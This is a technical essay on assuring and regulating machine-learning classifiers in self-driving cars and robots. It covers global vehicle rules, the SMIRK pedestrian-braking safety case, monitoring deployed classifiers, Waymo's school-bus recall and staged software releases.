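| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, full scheme planned for late 2027 | Powers to investigate and to suspend approval | A named company answers for how the car drives |
| US federal vehicle rules | Yes | Crash reports and recalls | No general approval before a driverless car goes on the road |
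| Chinese national standard | In the approval process in June 2026 | Builds on the UN rules | User training |

None of these rules sets a maximum calibration error or a minimum confidence score. The AI Act comes closest to addressing a classifier's uncertainty, because it requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to audit how they manage safety, run credible tests and present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). They are due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

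The rules consist of two texts under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 binds members of a 1958 agreement, which include the EU, the UK and Japan, unless they have opted out. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has a separate text called a global technical regulation. That text takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The United States and China "endorsed" the regulation, according to Xinhua, but this does not make it binding on carmakers there.

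The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the high-risk duties will not apply directly to robot arms, because the amendment also moved machinery out of that part of the Act. Equivalent duties must be added to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, and manufacturers should then need only one conformity assessment. Cars were already treated similarly, since the Act affects them through later vehicle legislation.

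The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this wording covers a network that stops changing after training, so a manufacturer should settle the point with that body early. If a manufacturer follows a voluntary European standard that the EU has officially listed, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

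Under the UK Act, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA deals with problems afterwards through investigations and recalls, as it did with Cruise. States such as California also require permits for driverless cars.

China is preparing a mandatory standard for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves with a person ready to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no one to take over within their operating domain, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Drafting had finished by June 2026, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). The draft includes standard test scenarios, which would give assessors something more definite to check than the UN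 rules do.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so the best one to study is for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and the entire safety case for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

SMIRK's radar first detects an object ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then compares the area around the detected object with the training data and applies some simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

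The operating domain is very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

Borg and colleagues built the safety case with AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that requires 34 artefacts, such as requirements, data sets, logs and arguments.

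| AMLAS stage | What it contains for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Scope | Two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else |
| Requirements | Limits on errors, position and speed of processing |
| Data | 4,928 simulated walks by eight human figures and 100 runs with five geometric shapes |
| Learning | A network trained on three of the figures and one shape |
| Verification | 208,884 images of three other figures and two other shapes |
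| Deployment | 38 scenarios with the complete simulated car, repeated with small random changes |

The next table gives the results on the verification images. For the fourth requirement, the limit is the one in SMIRK's written specification.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
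| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK has too many false positives without the cage. Adding the cage brings them well below the limit but increases the misses. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50.

In the tests of the complete car, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. In the other, the person started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape.

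### When withholding the brake is the safe direction

The safety cage treats an unfamiliar object as a reason not to brake. Borg, Bronson and colleagues explained this choice in an earlier paper, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021). They considered false braking the main hazard because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but can do little about a sudden stop that causes a rear-end collision. In that design, SMIRK would also ask the driver to take over.

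This reasoning doesn't fit SMIRK's operating domain, where there is no other traffic and needless braking cannot cause a rear-end collision. Needless braking could still jolt the people in the car, but that is much less serious than hitting a pedestrian. The choice makes more sense for a later version that drives in traffic, and the safety case for that version would have to include that justification.

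The driver also has little time. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond, the average given earlier for takeover requests, has 25 metres left and, braking at 7 m/s², hits the person at about 20 km/h. An attentive driver might respond faster, but emergency braking is mainly for inattentive drivers.

On the verification images, the cage removed 307 false positives within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses, or nine misses for each false positive removed. That ratio depends on the test images, 97% of which showed a person. Measured separately, the cage prevented false detections in about 5.2% of the images of shapes and caused misses in 1.8% of the images of people. If a share $q$ of the objects in the car's path are people, the cage reduces harm only if

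$$\frac{\text{harm of a miss}}{\text{harm of needless braking}} < \frac{0.052\,(1-q)}{0.018\,q}$$

The limit is about 3 when half of the objects are people and about 290 when only 1% are. With the penalties from the earlier example, 10,000 for hitting a person and 10 for needless hard braking, the ratio is 1,000 and the cage does more harm than good in both cases. If an attentive driver would save nine of every ten missed people, the ratio falls to 100, and the cage is worth having in the 1% case. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so its cage should make it slow down instead. Plain cubes and pyramids are a poor substitute for deer and plastic bags, so the 5.2% figure may be quite different on a real road.

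The road worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses, all of them within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues do not publish how many images show him within that distance, but all the human figures went through the same scenarios, so the number should be about 29,000. The cage therefore rejected him in about 9% of those images, which is above SMIRK's limit of 7%. The overall rate was lower, at 3.2%, because the cage rarely rejected the businesswoman or the child. It probably rejected the road worker more often because the figures in the training data all wore casual or business clothes.

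The consequences could be worse than a 9% miss rate per image because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the cage rejects the worker in the first image, the car never brakes for him, however clearly the network detects him afterwards. This matters mainly at lower speeds. At 40 km/h, the check starts 44 metres away, within the range where the cage rejected him, but at 70 km/h it starts farther out, where the cage added no misses.

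### What an assessor should check

An assessor should begin by comparing each result with the requirement as written. SMIRK's specification allows the network to miss the pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK with its cage scored 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues report the requirement as satisfied and don't explain the difference. It may be a simple slip, but it remained after a formal inspection of the requirements involving reviewers from several organisations.

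The assessor should also recalculate a few percentages from the raw counts. SMIRK's 94.4% is the number of correctly detected pedestrians divided by all images, including those that show only a cube or a pyramid, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. SMIRK detected the person in 98% of the images that contained one. This mistake makes the system look worse than it is, but the same mistake could hide a failure elsewhere.

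Independent test data are essential, and SMIRK's are better than most. Engineers from a different company led the verification and used human figures that the network had not trained on. But all eight figures come from the same simulator's catalogue and walk through the same scenery, so the test measures only how SMIRK handles new figures in familiar scenery. In the tests of the complete car, four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios used a figure from the training data.

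The verification set has more than 200,000 images but shows only three people. The testers ran the complete car through four scenarios with the road worker, twice each. If the cage stopped the car from braking for him in 9% of approaches, there would still be about a 50% chance that all eight runs succeeded.

Assessors should ask who chose the thresholds and why. SMIRK's developers set the network's confidence threshold at 0.448 to keep false positives within the limit on their own data, which is reasonable. The limits are harder to defend, because they were not derived from a tolerable number of collisions. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier research paper inspired the limits on misses and false positives. Borg and colleagues did check that SMIRK worked well in simulation with these limits.

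Known weaknesses should lead to a change in the design or the claim. SMIRK's developers found that the cage could not reliably tell people from cylinders at close range, so they switched it off within 10 metres and recorded this in a log of erroneous behaviour. The log also covers hidden pedestrians and distant children, but not the road worker. His case should be added as a defeater, which the developers could answer by training the cage on more kinds of clothing or by accepting a rejected object if later images look normal.

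### Process without numbers

A common criticism of these standards and laws is that they prescribe how to work but rarely how safe the result must be. For example, Japan's representative said at a UN session in March 2026 that the draft UN rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Two manufacturers could follow the same process, choose very different limits and both present a complete case.

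The usual argument against setting one limit for all classifiers is that it would be too weak for some machines and needlessly strict for others. A limit of 7% missed images may be tolerable in a car that takes ten images a second, has several seconds to react and has an attentive driver. The same limit would be dangerous for a robot arm that needs every frame in order to stop before it reaches a worker's hand.

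This is a good reason not to set one miss rate for every classifier, but regulators can still limit the harm from the whole machine. ISO 13849 already does something similar with its hourly failure rates. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles suggest, as an example, a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Kalra and Paddock's figure for US human drivers is equivalent to about 2.7 deaths over the same number of hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour. A US rule on emergency braking, issued in 2024 with a 2029 deadline, sets speeds at which cars must stop without touching a test dummy, by day and in the dark.

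The UN benchmark is less definite. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January 2026 draft requires a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Before a developer can test against that benchmark, someone has to decide how early such a driver would notice a child in fog. Guidance may cover some of these details. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft on what evidence authorities should expect, with further work due by September 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, treats the rules as a starting point and expects them to need further refinement.

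Regulators should set the tolerable harm for each kind of use, and developers should publish how they calculated their classifier's permitted miss rate from it. For SMIRK, this would mean stating how many collisions a limit of 7% missed images allows, which its safety case does not do.

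## Monitoring the classifier in service

A safety case includes predictions about how a classifier will perform, and the developer can check them only by recording what happens once the car or robot is in use. Nobody labels the objects on a real road, so the developer has to look for signs of error instead. The table lists five signs, each with an example alarm rule.

| What to record | When to raise an alarm |
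|---|---|
| Declined cases | The share of objects the classifier declines leaves its normal range |
| Sensor disagreements | Lidar finds person-sized objects without a camera box more often than in testing |
| Sudden label changes | An object's label changes twice within two seconds |
| Near misses | The car has to brake harder than 4 m/s² to avoid a person |
| Shifts in the inputs | The mix of weather, light and places implies a miss rate above the limit |

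Suppose a classifier normally declines to classify 2% of objects. If it sees 10,000 objects in a day, it should decline about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. Limits set three standard deviations from the mean are then 158 and 242. The lower limit matters too, because a sudden drop in declined objects may mean that the network now gives high confidence scores to objects it used to decline. Declined objects also cluster on foggy mornings, so engineers should widen the limits to match the actual variation between days.

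The car should slow down when a label changes or its sensors disagree, and engineers can total these events across the fleet to find which objects and junctions cause the most. For near misses, the car can log the deceleration it needed to stop from speed $v$ in distance $d$, which is $v^2/2d$. A car at 40 km/h that starts braking 12 metres from a person needs about 5 m/s², which is over the limit in the table even if nobody is hurt.

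A shift in the inputs can raise the miss rate of an unchanged network. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 on dry days, three at night and ten in rain or fog. If the test data are 80% dry days, 15% night and 5% rain or fog, the network misses an average of 1.75 pedestrians in 10,000. In a wetter city with a mix of 60%, 25% and 15%, it misses 2.85 in 10,000, or 63% more.

### Errors that nobody noticed

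A person whom every sensor misses leaves no entry in any of these logs unless the car hits them. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution works for sensors. Suppose the camera finds 9,500 people, the lidar finds 9,000, and 8,900 of these are the same people. If the sensors' misses are independent, the true number is about

$$\frac{9{,}500 \times 9{,}000}{8{,}900} \approx 9{,}607$$

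Together the sensors found 9,600, so about seven were missed by both. Fog that blinds both at once makes this estimate too low, and the logs alone are not enough to tell by how much.

Developers can find more of these errors by running a larger network, too slow for the car, on the recordings. Software can also trace a person back from a frame where they are close and obvious to find the moment when the car should have detected them. People can label a random sample of uneventful recordings, but confirming a very low miss rate this way requires as many pedestrians as the original test did.

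The other source is someone outside the company. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and most of what the public knows about Waymo's best-documented failure comes from their recordings. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports in Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car.

### The school bus recall

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report about a driverless Waymo in Atlanta. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes how the car came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and then drove around the front of it near students who were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

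Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's own account. Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that, also on 22 September, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm retracted. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found a fault. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The rollout finished eight weeks, or about 16 million miles of driving, after the first event Waymo knew of.

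The fault came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the way. The fix stopped the feature from overriding the need to stay stopped.

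In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo for NHTSA on 24 November to ask whether it had paused service at school times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

### Violations after the update

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, lists more violations than that, 19 since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against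 the fix, because some cars did not get it until 17 November.

A violation on 1 December is much stronger evidence. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed, according to a district official in Fox Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

In early December the district lent Waymo its car park to collect data and provided seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Waymo brought two cars. "After that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The number of violations reached 24 by mid-January 2026, and the NTSB later added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating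 another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

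The total number of incidents is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the opening document, in which NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents", lists eight citations from the Austin district and withholds both Waymo's count and the total as confidential. Austin had counted 16 incidents by 18 November 2025. If NHTSA included all 16, at least 17 more must have followed for most to have come after the fix, but the district had added only eight by mid-January. Either violations continued well into 2026 or NHTSA knows of many that the district has not announced.

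Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. At the rate of 1.5 violations a week in the district's letter, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 over those roughly 20 school weeks, so the cars have probably improved a lot if the cameras and police still catch every case. By the rule of three, though, 20 weeks without a violation is still compatible with a rate of one every seven weeks. The record also doesn't cover districts without cameras.

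### Failing to recognise the bus or failing to wait

| Incident | Recognition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the recall, autumn 2025 | Car slowed or stopped for the bus | Drove on to get out of the way |
| 1 December 2025 | Not known | Passed after the lights had flashed for nearly a minute |
| 12 January 2026 | Car stopped but was unsure about the bus's signals | Drove on after a remote agent's wrong answer |
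| Cars that never stopped, according to the district | May have missed the bus or its signals | Not known |

Waymo attributed the fault behind the recall to prediction and planning, so a log of the classifier's output could have shown a correct "school bus" label throughout. The January incident did involve doubt about recognition, because the car had to send a query about whether the bus's signals were active. Waymo may have suspected a wider recognition problem, since it told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

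To separate the two kinds of failure, an investigator needs the car's labels, forecasts and planned path for each incident. NHTSA demanded these from Waymo in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including video with the planned and predicted paths drawn beside the scene. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, which would show how many Waymo's own monitoring caught.

Waymo has since recalled cars for another failure to act on a correct detection. It reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. Developers should therefore record broken traffic rules as well as classifier errors, and a single violation of a rule that protects children should trigger an alert.

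### Waymo's crash rates and what they measure

Waymo said when it announced the school bus recall that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That agrees with a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. The paper covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

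| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 85% fewer |

Kusano and colleagues counted Waymo's crashes using its reports to NHTSA. The human crash rates came from police records for the same areas, adjusted upwards because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check its crash reports. The differences are also too large for ordinary errors in the human rates to explain. Waymo updates the comparison on its website as its mileage grows.

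The good crash record is compatible with the repeated failure around school buses, because no bus incident ended in a collision and so none added to the crash rate. Suppose each illegal pass had a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. At 1.5 passes a week, a fleet driving two million miles a week would hit one child about every 13 years on average, or every 1.3 billion miles. Comparing crash rates could not detect the problem in time to be useful.

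Crash rates also include collisions in which the classifier made no error. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a filing on an Austin collision involving a Waymo stopped at a red light. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a parked car. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). If so, the crash counts against Waymo even though the detector worked. Crash rates also omit detection errors that don't lead to a collision, such as missing a child on an otherwise empty stretch of pavement whom the car does not hit.

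A fair comparison with human drivers would use illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, while Koopman roughly estimated that they broke the rule perhaps ten times as often. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. At 1.5 illegal passes a week, Waymo would account for about 54 in a 36-week school year, or one in 130 of the total. Its cars were therefore worse than average if they made up fewer than one in 130 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. Waymo can count those encounters, and NHTSA has asked it to do so for every vehicle.

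### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. Their software already included the feature for priority vehicles, which by Waymo's account caused no problems around school buses until the August release changed the predictions the feature relied on. The earlier miles were therefore evidence only about the combination of components used before that release. Few of the most recent miles can have involved school buses, because schools were closed for the summer.

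According to Koopman, if the fault was new, safety on past miles did not predict safety on later ones, and if it was old, Waymo either failed to notice it or failed to act. Waymo's report supports the view that the fault was new, but some of the counts leave open the possibility that it was old. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release. The dates of the individual violations would show whether any came before the release.

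A developer can recover some of the lost evidence by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. If they classify 400 of a million encounters differently, people need to examine only those 400 to find out whether the update made the classifier worse. Recordings become less useful once the new version would have made the vehicle drive differently, because the other road users in them can't react. The comparison also can't reveal errors that both versions share.

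### Releasing an update in stages

Staged release puts new software on a few cars first, so that a fault does less harm before someone finds it. Suppose each of 3,000 cars meets five stopped school buses a week, and an update makes a car pass one in 50 of them illegally. Updating the whole fleet at once would cause about 300 violations in the first week. Updating only 30 cars would cause about three, with a 95% chance of at least one, and a single violation is enough to halt the release.

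This works much less well for rarer faults. If the update causes one illegal pass in 5,000 stopped buses, the 30 cars would need almost two years to have the same chance of revealing it. A developer can work out how long each stage should last from the harm it would accept in the next. By the rule of three, if all $n$ encounters so far have been clean, a stage with $m$ encounters a week could produce up to

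$$\frac{3m}{n}$$

failures in its first week. Moving from 30 cars to 300 means 1,500 encounters a week. To keep the expected failures to one, the developer needs 4,500 clean encounters first, which would take the 30 cars 30 weeks.

Most companies would not wait that long, so they have to create the encounters themselves. If two cars each approach a bus once every two minutes, they make 240 approaches in a four-hour session. If none fails, the failure rate can be bounded at one in 80, which is still far too weak. The early stages of a release must also include the right places and seasons. Waymo's August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first event that Waymo linked to the fault came about a week later, so the gradual start had not exposed the fault.

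Releasing a fix slowly also leaves the old fault in the remaining cars for longer. The last citation that Waymo linked to the fault dates from 14 November, three days before the fix was complete. A company can avoid this trade-off by shrinking the operating domain until it has evidence that the fix works. The Austin district asked Waymo to stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., but Waymo refused. It did restrict where its cars could go while it worked on a remedy for the flood fault, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). A similar limit around school buses would have lost Waymo some business but prevented most of the later violations.

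### Incident reports for robots at work

Under a standing order from 2021, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Waymo filed its report on the Santa Monica collision within five days. The order does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything, so NHTSA had to request information about those incidents separately.

Reporting rules for robots at work depend even more on injury. US employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration about a worker's death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. These rules apply to all machinery and don't require an employer to report that a robot failed to detect a worker whom a laser scanner then protected, or to submit the classifier's scores after an injury. No one publishes the hours that robots spend near people, so an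 analyst could not calculate an hourly injury rate even after counting every reported injury.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to keep safety records but to show them to the authorities only on request. Private registers fill a few of the gaps. One of them, The Machine Record, lists the 2026 query about Waymo's school bus fix. That entry relies on press reports, which rarely cover a classifier's failure to detect a hand in a warehouse.

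A company that buys such a robot should use the purchase contract to require a log of every protective stop, every override and every case in which the scanner detected a person the classifier had missed, along with the hours worked and the software version. The manufacturer could then combine the logs from all its customers, since a fault that occurs once a year at each of 50 sites looks like chance at any single site.
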